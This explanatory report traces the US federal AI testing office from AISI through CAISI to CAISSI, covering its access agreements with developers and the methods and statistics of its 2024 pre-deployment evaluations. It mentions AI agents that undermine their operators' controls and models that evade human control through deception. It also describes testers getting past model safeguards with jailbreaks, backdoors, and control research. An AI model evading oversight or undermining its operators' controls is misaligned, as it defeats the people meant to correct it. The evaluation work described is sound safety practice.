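# Preserving Federal AI Testing Capacity After the US AI Safety Institute Became CAISI

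## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and how did federal model testing begin?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a federal office for testing advanced AI models. The Commerce Department set it up in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. The office still exists but has changed names twice. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The newest name appears in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November request for public comment on a draft document. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term now used across NIST's website, including as the title of its general page on AI, *Super intelligence*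 (2017), last revised in September 2026.

Under both names, the center has tested models and written guidance on how to test them. No statute created it, and as of early December 2026 there was no sign of one that would make it permanent. A president or commerce secretary can therefore rename, redirect or close it, which is why some members of Congress and groups outside government have tried to establish it in law.

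### A measurement agency

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. According to NIST's own history, it did so because American industry was working with "a second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of the United Kingdom and Germany. NIST's laboratories now support work on atomic clocks, computer chips and electronic health records. Congress gave the bureau its present name in 1988 and widened its responsibilities, according to Counsel Stack's legal reference entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

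NIST does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards, according to *NIST*, a short profile from IEEE. Its mission is to advance measurement science, standards and technology to benefit industry and the public. Its main AI document before the institute existed, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, is also voluntary and helps organizations manage the risks of their AI systems.

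NIST can publish a method for measuring whether a model helps someone break into a computer network, and it can run the measurement itself if a company agrees. It has no general power to demand the model or to stop a release when the result is bad. A company may show an unfinished product more readily to an agency that cannot fine it, but the company can also decline.

### Frontier models and tests before release

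A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024, reprinted in the Daily Compilation of Presidential Documents, similarly defines it as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance", judged by public benchmarks or similar assessments. A model stops counting as frontier when better ones arrive, and testers then have to start again on the new ones.

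A pre-deployment evaluation tests such a model before its developer releases it to the public. In a cyber evaluation, for instance, a tester might give the model software with a flaw, then see whether the model finds the flaw and writes a working attack. This measures capability, meaning what the model can do when someone pushes it. Testers also use red-teaming, in which people act as adversaries and look for harmful outputs or unexpected behavior.

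Testing before release matters because the developer can still add safeguards against harmful use (refusals, filters and monitoring) or hold the model back. After release the developer has fewer options, and it has the fewest if it has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its outputs, because anyone can then keep a copy.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and it was published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Two parts of the order concern testing.

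Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing safe AI systems and for red-teaming them. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities "through which AI could cause harm", such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to help make test environments available.

In Section 4.2, Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial supply for national defense, and directed the commerce secretary to require reports from companies building "dual-use foundation models". The companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their own red-team tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, the reports had to cover any tests the company had run on biological weapons, on finding and exploiting software flaws, on using software to influence real or virtual events, and on the possibility that a model could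 copy itself. Under an interim threshold, the reporting requirement applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Companies had to submit the reports, but they did the testing themselves. Section 4.2 did not require anyone to give a model to federal evaluators.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has outlasted the reporting rule. It covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples: the model might make it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities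 automatically; or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". A model with such capabilities meets the definition even if it has safeguards. NIST repeated the three examples in the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidance for developers.

Section 4.1 of the order assigns its tasks to the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, and does not mention a new institute. The Commerce Department created the institute in response to the order. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on November 1, 2023, in Britain, where governments had gathered for the AI Safety Summit and the British were launching their own institute. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* quoted her as saying it would "create rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use". Besides model testing, the founding release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *At the Direction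 of President Biden* (2023), listed developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, giving outside researchers places to test, and addressing "known impacts" of AI as well as emerging risks.

The next day NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and civil society groups into a consortium to support the work. More than 200 joined, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* names Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi, a NIST official, as the chief technology officer.

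### What the institute was for in 2024

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision for the institute on May 21, 2024. According to NIST's summary, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision starts from two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It derives three goals from these principles, which are to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support institutions and coordination in the field. The problems it names include a lack of standardized metrics for frontier AI and immature testing methods. A month earlier, NIST's *AI Fact Sheet* (2024) had described the institute's purpose in terms the agency had long used, as helping to "empower a new measurement science".

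These goals are broad enough to fit almost any research program. The specific list of risks came five months later, in President Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024. In it, Biden made AISI the government's main contact for AI developers on voluntary testing and directed the Commerce Department to build "an enduring capability" to lead unclassified pre-deployment tests. The tests were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy. Where appropriate, they were also to address risks to civil rights and civil liberties, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and threats to free expression.

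AISI had 180 days to seek preliminary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum spells out what those tests should look for:

- help with offensive cyber operations
- faster development of biological or chemical weapons
- malicious behavior that the model carries out autonomously
- automated development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

The last two items, listed alongside the weapons risks, concern what an AI system might do with little or no human direction. AISI had a head start on the assignment because it had signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, as MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security Bolstering AISI* noted.

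Other agencies were assigned the classified testing. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to develop tests of whether models could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy, which maintains the nuclear arsenal, was to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, as delivered and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make them more dangerous. Energy, Homeland Security and AISI were to draw up a joint plan for classified tests of chemical and biological threats. All agencies that tested AI systems for safety had to send AISI their results within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules, and AISI was to report to the president at least once a year.

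The memorandum also said that if AISI or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, AISI would report the finding and any recommended remedies to the developer. AISI had no further role toward the company and could not order a delay.

### Executive decision, and the three things Congress can do

Everything described so far rested on executive decisions: a president's order, a department's announcement, and a president's memorandum. The word "enduring" appears in the memorandum, but the closing provisions make the whole document "subject to the availability of appropriations".

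President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. NIST's *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* is now a single sentence recording the revocation. The institute continued because the Commerce Department, which had created it, chose to keep it.

Congress added section 278h–1 to title 15 of the US Code through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* lists that act and the revoked order in the same set of notes. Only Congress can repeal the section, whereas Trump could cancel Biden's order with a line in an order of his own. NIST had cited both in the second draft of AI 800-1, but after January 20 the order was no longer in force.

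People who want to secure the center talk about codifying, authorizing and appropriating, which are easy to confuse. If Congress passed a law saying NIST "shall maintain" a center for testing AI models, that would codify the center, and a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it. If the same law permitted spending of up to $50 million a year on the center, that would be an authorization, which doesn't itself provide any money. If Congress then provided $10 million in the yearly spending law, that would be the appropriation, and the center could spend $10 million. Without an appropriation, the center would exist in law but have no money to pay staff. Congress can also fund an office that no statute establishes. Members introduced bills to codify the institute as early as 2024.

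The case for codification rests on continuity as well as the fear of closure. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, raised the continuity concern at a House hearing in early 2026, saying it is "unhealthy for us to have every successive administration spin up a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk reported. Testing staff build up methods and contacts over years, and some of these could be lost each time an agency starts over.

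### Why test what developers already test?

AI companies run their own evaluations before release, and some hire outside firms to run more, so a government needs a reason to repeat the work.

One reason for the federal government to test AI models is secrecy. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerous, the tester has to know which answers are correct, and the law restricts that knowledge. The Energy Department can build tests from restricted nuclear data and classified threat information, but most company staff aren't allowed to see them. This is a strong case for federal testing but a weaker one for testing at NIST, because the classified work on cyber and nuclear risks went to the NSA and the Energy Department in 2024. NIST offered companies a single, civilian point of contact. That division of work has since become less clear, because the center's newer agreements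 with developers support testing in classified settings, according to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

Government testing is also independent of the seller. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to release it, and it decides which of its test results to publish. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, said in 2023 that AI firms could not "mark their own homework". The center's director, Chris Fall, made the same case in the May 2026 release, calling "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. This independence is limited, because an office that tests only with a company's consent can measure impartially but does not fully control which models it tests, or when.

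Officials also need to know what AI can do, whether or not a given model is dangerous, because they write export rules, defend networks and plan for attacks. Without government testers, they would have to rely on the companies' claims. The May 2026 release lists "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities" among the purposes of the agreements. Obernolte added a domestic use for this knowledge, calling the center's evaluations essential to a "regulatory toolbox" for the agencies that oversee particular industries.

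A counterargument is that developers and private evaluators know the models better. The developer chose the training data, watched the model improve over months and knows which prompts and tools bring out its best performance. A federal team that gets access shortly before launch may fail to detect an ability the model has, and its report would then lend government authority to a false assurance. Private evaluators can often pay more and hire faster than a federal agency. Government documents partly support this view. In 2023 NIST said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry", and it asked consortium members to bring expertise, models and data. Order 14110 directed the Energy Department to consult private laboratories and third-party evaluators, and to use existing solutions, when it built its testing tools.

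The strength of the objection depends on the risk being tested. For general skill at programming or mathematics, the government has no special knowledge, and the developer has a large advantage. For weapons and state-backed hacking, a good test requires knowledge of both the model and the threat. Neither the developer nor the government has both, which favors joint testing over testing by either alone.

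Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, raised a narrower doubt at the hearing where Obernolte spoke. He supported codifying the center, but said the most important thing was for it "to focus on what NIST is really good at", by which he meant standards. MeriTalk does not report that he objected to testing itself. Still, a center that mostly wrote standards would need different staff from one that mostly tested models, and would have much less use for early access to models.

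## What changed when the institute was renamed?

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he kept its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, its voluntary dealings with companies and its place in NIST. He removed "safety" from the name and gave the center new work assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, changed the vocabulary but kept the list of tasks almost word for word.

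### January to May 2025

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179. Section 5 of that order (Federal Register, 2025) required three of his advisers to immediately review all "policies, directives, regulations, orders, and other actions" that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Those actions plausibly included the creation of the institute. Trump also asked for an AI action plan, which the White House published in July.

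Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in early February. Later that month, Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary employees, who are usually in their first year or two in a federal job and have little protection against dismissal. The threat was serious for the institute, which was barely a year old and had many recent hires. In the end, NIST dismissed about 70 people across the agency in early March, according to press reports.

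In March, Will Knight reported in Wired that NIST had sent members of the institute's research consortium a new version of their cooperative agreement. NIST deleted references to AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills it wanted from members. It added a request to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", which it tied to human flourishing and economic competitiveness, two aims Trump had named in Order 14179. NIST also removed work on authenticating content and labeling synthetic content, although authentication had been one of the institute's founding tasks. Members therefore saw the new priorities about three months before Lutnick announced them.

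The British government had also dropped "safety" from its institute's name in February, when it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

### Lutnick's statement of June 3, 2025

The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the institute's new name and lists six tasks for it. Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This complaint is hard to apply to an institute that could not regulate, and Biden's reporting requirement for companies had already ended with his order. The statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name.

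Lutnick made the center "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had given AISI much the same role. With a single contact, a company doesn't have to deal separately with several departments.

The first task on the center's list is to write guidance on measuring and strengthening the security of AI systems and to help industry draft voluntary standards. It is to do this with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does the agency's computing and cybersecurity work. In computing, security usually means protection against an attacker, while safety also covers harm a system does with no attacker involved.

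The second task is closest to AISI's old work. The center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and evaluators and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations are meant to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons."

Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". If it means risks that someone has already shown to be real, the instruction is awkward for a testing office, because testers often run evaluations to find out whether a risk exists. If it means risks that a test could show, the center may look for almost anything it can measure. The words "such as" also leave the list open. Biden had explicitly named autonomy, whereas under Lutnick's wording a director could probably defend testing how models behave when they act on their own, but could also ignore the subject.

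Two further tasks concern foreign AI. The first is to compare the capabilities of American and adversary systems, follow the adoption of foreign systems and assess "the state of international AI competition". The second is to look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input. Neither task necessarily requires a company's consent, because the center can download any model with published weights. The center has since evaluated open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appears in a NIST news list.

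The clause on backdoors covers only "adversaries' AI systems". Lutnick said in his introduction that the department would identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems developed "in the U.S. and abroad", so the center may examine an American model for covert behavior, but it has no specific instruction to do so.

The fifth task is to coordinate tests with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies. This largely continues the 2024 arrangement.

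The last task, and the furthest from testing, is to represent American interests abroad, guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards." Promoting American industry is not new for NIST, but the center now measures the risks of American models while also arguing against foreign rules on them. A European regulator has some reason to wonder whether a reassuring evaluation from the center is meant to measure risk or to discourage regulation. There is less reason for doubt if the center publishes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

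Lutnick left the center inside NIST and told it to work regularly with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. He announced no new legal powers or funding.

### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. It is a list of recommended policies and carries no funding, but in it the administration gave the center more specific work than Lutnick had. The center was to:

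- evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, drawing on agencies with expertise in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- build and maintain national security evaluations with security agencies and research institutions
- look for backdoors and malign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy
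- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points
- help publish guidance that federal agencies can use to evaluate AI for their own purposes, and hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year
- support a research program on interpretability, control and robustness, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and help organize a hackathon to test AI systems
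- help American developers protect their models from hackers and insiders, and help Homeland Security set up a center for sharing information on AI threats
- contribute to standards for high-security data centers and to the Pentagon's frameworks for responsible AI
- help bring AI into the standards and practices of incident response teams

Interpretability research tries to explain why a model produces a given output, and control research seeks ways to keep a system within limits even if it works against those limits. Both were established subjects in AI safety. Neither is on Lutnick's list, so the Action Plan brought back some research that a reader of the June statement might have thought had ended.

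The center treated the AI Action Plan as its program of work. On a recruitment page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, NIST looked for experts "to help us deliver on America's AI Action Plan" and offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits.

Incident response was one of these tasks. NIST held a workshop on it in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. NIST then planned to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents. One part of the update would cover cyberattacks involving AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The distinction matters because an AI system can make a harmful decision even if no one has broken into it. Participants warned that automated attacks and failing agents (AI systems that carry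 out tasks by taking actions themselves) might move faster than human responders.

In October 2026 the center published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency for cyber defense. They apply to AI agents that, without instruction, undermine the rules and controls their operators set during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the practices call for developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained it before the agents resume work, and notify the government. NIST presented the document as progress on the Action Plan, then fifteen months old.

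### Was the first renaming cosmetic?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit that lobbies on AI policy, welcomed the change in June 2025. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes ARI's president, Brad Carson, describing it as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson pointed to the work on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation, and to the inclusion of domestic as well as foreign models. He saw bipartisan support for the change and asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority. Because he was asking a Republican Congress, Carson had good reason to stress what the two administrations shared, but the tasks he cited are all in Lutnick's text.

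Paulo Carvao, writing at Harvard, took the opposite view a month later. Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming marked a deeper change in national priorities, even though it might look like "another act of bureaucratic housekeeping". He thought the government had moved away from a vision of AI governance that emphasizes reducing long-term risk and holding developers accountable to the public, and toward a competing one that puts innovation, speed and global competitiveness first. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, reported more neutrally that the center's "priority focus areas also have been adjusted."

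Carson and Carvao both wrote before the Action Plan, and later events partly support each of them. The evidence for Carson is that the center kept its relationships with developers and added new ones. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before and after release. It also kept working with the UK institute, and NIST's news list includes a joint exercise by the two.

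Carvao's argument concerns the purpose of the testing. A March 2026 NIST presentation featuring the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, included a slide listing five focus areas. As NIST (2026) worded them, the center would support the adoption of AI across the American economy, shape the international environment in favor of American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. Two of the five are about adoption, and none mentions testing models before release or the weapons risks in Lutnick's statement. The slide is weak evidence of how staff spend their time, and testing could come under "secure deployment", but it does show how the center chose to introduce itself. NIST also described its new AI consortium as focused on "AI innovation and adoption", although the consortium's six task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

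The center also renegotiated its older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Carvao's contrast probably overstates the difference between the old institute and the new one. Most of the tests Biden asked for in October 2024 concerned national security, and AISI could not hold companies to account. But Carson's phrase "core mission" fits only if that mission was security testing. The renaming made little difference to evaluations of whether a model helps hackers, but it made a larger difference to research on discrimination or synthetic media, which does not fit easily under either security or competition.

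### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second renaming followed Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House published the text that day as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), and its *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

Trump's stated reason for the new name is that federal terminology "should reflect the transformative capabilities of these technologies", according to the text of the order in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, to the extent the law permits. The newspaper gave a different motive, that Trump wanted to improve the technology's image amid public anger over electricity prices and jobs. It cited a Quinnipiac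 University poll in which 71 percent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI.

In the order, "super intelligence," or "SI," covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as the National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov* explained. An ordinary program that makes predictions or recommendations can therefore count as super intelligence in a federal document. In philosophy and computer science, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people in nearly every field. The center's new name does not mean that the government believes such systems already exist, or that the center tests only exceptionally powerful systems.

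The new name was in use by October 12, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on plans for three of the center's officials. The center most likely changed its name because of Trump's order, in the two weeks after he signed it. NIST's page for the center gives neither a date nor the name of the official who made the decision. The new name also moves "innovation" ahead of "standards".

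Other offices also changed their names. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center. On November 13 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, and the department said existing programs would "continue uninterrupted", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. Because several offices changed names around the same time, the center's new name is poor evidence of a plan specific to it.

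The institute's official tasks barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's 2025 statement, in the same order, with "SI" in place of "AI". They still include the focus on "demonstrable risks" and the work against foreign regulation. The only other difference is that the current page refers to "NIST staff" where the statement twice named the Information Technology Laboratory as a partner. NIST does not explain this edit, which might reflect a change in how the agency divides its AI work or might just be shorter wording.

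Trump did not require agencies to rewrite older documents, so the center's earlier evaluations still carry the name CAISI, including one of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 that NIST displays on the CAISSI page. The legal meaning of the new term may still change. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence, which only Congress can adopt, and to say whether it should modify, expand or replace the current legal definition of artificial intelligence.

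## How does the center get access to a model and test it?

The center cannot demand an unreleased American model, so it gets access through agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The developers let the center's staff test models before and after release, and the staff report back on what they find.

### The agreements

AISI signed its first access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (August 29, 2024) describes a memorandum of understanding with each company. AISI would receive access to the company's major new models before and after their public release, and they would do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. AISI also planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

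By May 2026 the center had renegotiated both memoranda to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. It announced the three newer agreements on May 5. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail than the 2024 announcement about what developers hand over, which "frequently" includes models with reduced or removed safeguards. The purposes NIST stated in 2024 concerned safety risks and ways to mitigate them, while those it stated in 2026 concerned national security, voluntary product improvements and the state of international AI competition.

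Anthropic has since promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also promised technical staff to work alongside them and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Computing time is valuable to testers because a thorough evaluation means running a large model many times. But a center that relies on a company's staff and computers is less independent of that company.

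In return, developers get expertise they may not have. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the center's technical, scientific and national security knowledge complements Microsoft's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Google declined to comment.

NIST's announcements don't include the agreements' confidentiality terms. The center has tested models that are still unreleased, and NIST does not name them. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a company wants to protect its unreleased products and a detailed report on a model's weapons knowledge could help someone misuse it. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking most of the center's work.

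A developer can also withdraw. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the original memoranda as not legally binding, and in a 2025 statement Lutnick told the center to make "voluntary" agreements. A developer could instead stay in but give the center less, for instance by sending a model only a few days before launch, and the public would have trouble noticing.

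### One evaluation, step by step

AISI and the UK institute published detailed accounts of two evaluations they ran together in late 2024, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and one of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The center has probably refined its methods since then, but these reports show how it tests a model.

The developer first gives testers access for a limited period before release. The model they receive may differ from the one the public gets. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. The early version also lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. The released model could therefore have been more capable than the tested one and harder to misuse.

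Testers who want to measure a model's capabilities often need a version that doesn't refuse requests. If a model declines to write an attack, they learn that its safeguards worked, but not whether it could write the attack for someone who got past them. To measure the safeguards themselves, testers need them switched on.

The staff then choose tasks for each type of risk. As NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* explains, some tasks are questions with known answers, usually graded by another model. In agent tasks, the model uses software tools to reach a goal inside a virtual computer. Experts also watch the model work to judge its strengths and limits, and red-teamers try to make it answer malicious requests.

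For its cyber tests, AISI used Cybench, a set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers took from four professional hacking competitions. In each challenge, the contestant must break into a system or piece of code and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". The time the first human team took to solve each challenge, from under ten minutes to many hours, gives a rough measure of its difficulty.

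An agent task runs as a loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to run.
3. The software runs the command in the virtual computer, adds the result to the record and returns to the first step.

In the o1 cyber tests, an attempt failed if the model produced 100 messages without submitting the flag.

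Before the full evaluation, staff do a trial run on a separate "development set" of tasks and check the results for problems with the setup. If a confusing prompt or a missing program is holding the model back, they fix it. Real users have months to work out such improvements, so a careless setup would produce a score that is too low. With o1, problems remained after the first full run, so staff made more corrections and ran everything again.

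Staff also run tasks repeatedly. Each model attempted every Cybench challenge ten times, and AISI counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure called Pass@10. This measure suits cyberattacks because a hacker can usually tell whether an attack worked and try again if it didn't. AISI also reported Pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt.

Much of the subject expertise comes from other agencies. AISI set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) in November 2024 to bring these experts together. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, AISI chaired it, and the founding members were the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NSA took part through the Defense Department, and the Energy Department brought ten of its national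 laboratories, including the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

TRAINS members develop new tests and join red-teaming exercises and joint risk assessments. Their subjects include nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. For the o1 evaluation, specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of the models' attempts at the Cybench challenges. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models' abilities might carry over to real operations. An expert reading a transcript can notice that a model failed because of one small mistake, which an automatic score would not show.

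The newer agreements allow classified testing, in which officials can keep the tasks secret. AISI's 2024 tests used public collections of questions and challenges. Anyone can inspect a public test, but a model's training data may include the answers.

The two institutes shared their initial findings with the developer before release. They did not approve or reject either model. In both reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release".

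### What the 2024 tests found

The institutes compared each model with similar ones that were already public, which they called reference models. Both NIST's summary of the Sonnet test and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* give the main scores:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI: 40 public cyber challenges, solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
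| UK institute: "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| AISI: improving a machine-learning model, on a scale where 100% is the best human improvement | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK institute: software engineering, solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK institute: general reasoning, solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Published sources disagree about o1's score on the apprentice-level tasks. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI gives 46 percent, the same as the best reference model, while NIST's summary gives 36 percent. Depending on which figure is correct, o1 was either as good as an existing model at these tasks or clearly worse.

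AISI tested the models' biology skills with LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet scored well below human experts on every category except questions about tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, Sonnet beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also raised o1's scores. Testing the models alone therefore understated what a biologist could do with them and ordinary software. The UK institute also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

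The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. AISI got past them in most cases with jailbreaks (inputs designed to defeat a model's safeguards) that were already public. The UK institute used both public and private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Both noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems.

NIST concluded that o1 performed about as well as the reference models, apart from additional abilities on cryptography challenges. Frontier models have since become far more capable than both systems, so the 2024 scores are mainly useful as examples of the method. OpenAI mentioned the government tests in its safety report on o1 but did not include the results.

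### How much can a few dozen tasks show?

Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 cyber challenges, and the best reference model solved 14. NIST warned that small differences might fall within the margin of error.

The institutes expressed that margin as a standard error. They scored each task, took the standard deviation *s* of the scores, and divided it by the square root of the number of tasks *N*:

standard error = *s* / √*N*

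The o1 report divides by √(*N* − 1), which makes almost no difference with 40 tasks. For o1's 45 percent, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 29 to 61 percent.

Both o1 and the best reference model attempted the same 40 challenges, so they can be compared challenge by challenge. Of these, o1 solved 18 and the best reference model solved 14. According to NIST, o1 solved every challenge that any reference model did, so it solved four that the best reference model missed. If the two models were equally good, four differences would all favor the same model one time in eight, so this is some evidence that o1 was better, but not strong evidence.

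These error bars mostly reflect how the score might change with a different sample of tasks. They do not cover the effect of a different agent design, as US AISI and UK AISI pointed out, or of a larger budget. The institutes spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so someone willing to pay for more attempts might get better results.

More attempts don't always help much, though. o1 solved 35 percent of the Cybench challenges on an average attempt and 45 percent given ten attempts. It failed all ten attempts on more than half of the challenges and succeeded in about 78 percent of its attempts on the rest. If it had had a 35 percent chance of solving every challenge on each attempt, it would have solved about 99 percent of them given ten attempts.

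Repeating one long task raises a different problem. The UK institute has a network-attack range, a simulated network on which a model tries to complete an attack. One model finished 3 of 10 runs and a later version finished 6 of 10, which is not enough to conclude that the later version was twice as good.

A common way to estimate the uncertainty in a success rate from a small number of runs is the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, its limits are:

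[ *p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95 percent interval, *z* is 1.96. With *n* = 10, the interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent when *p* = 0.3 and from about 31 to 83 percent when *p* = 0.6. A true success rate of 50 percent, for example, is compatible with either result.

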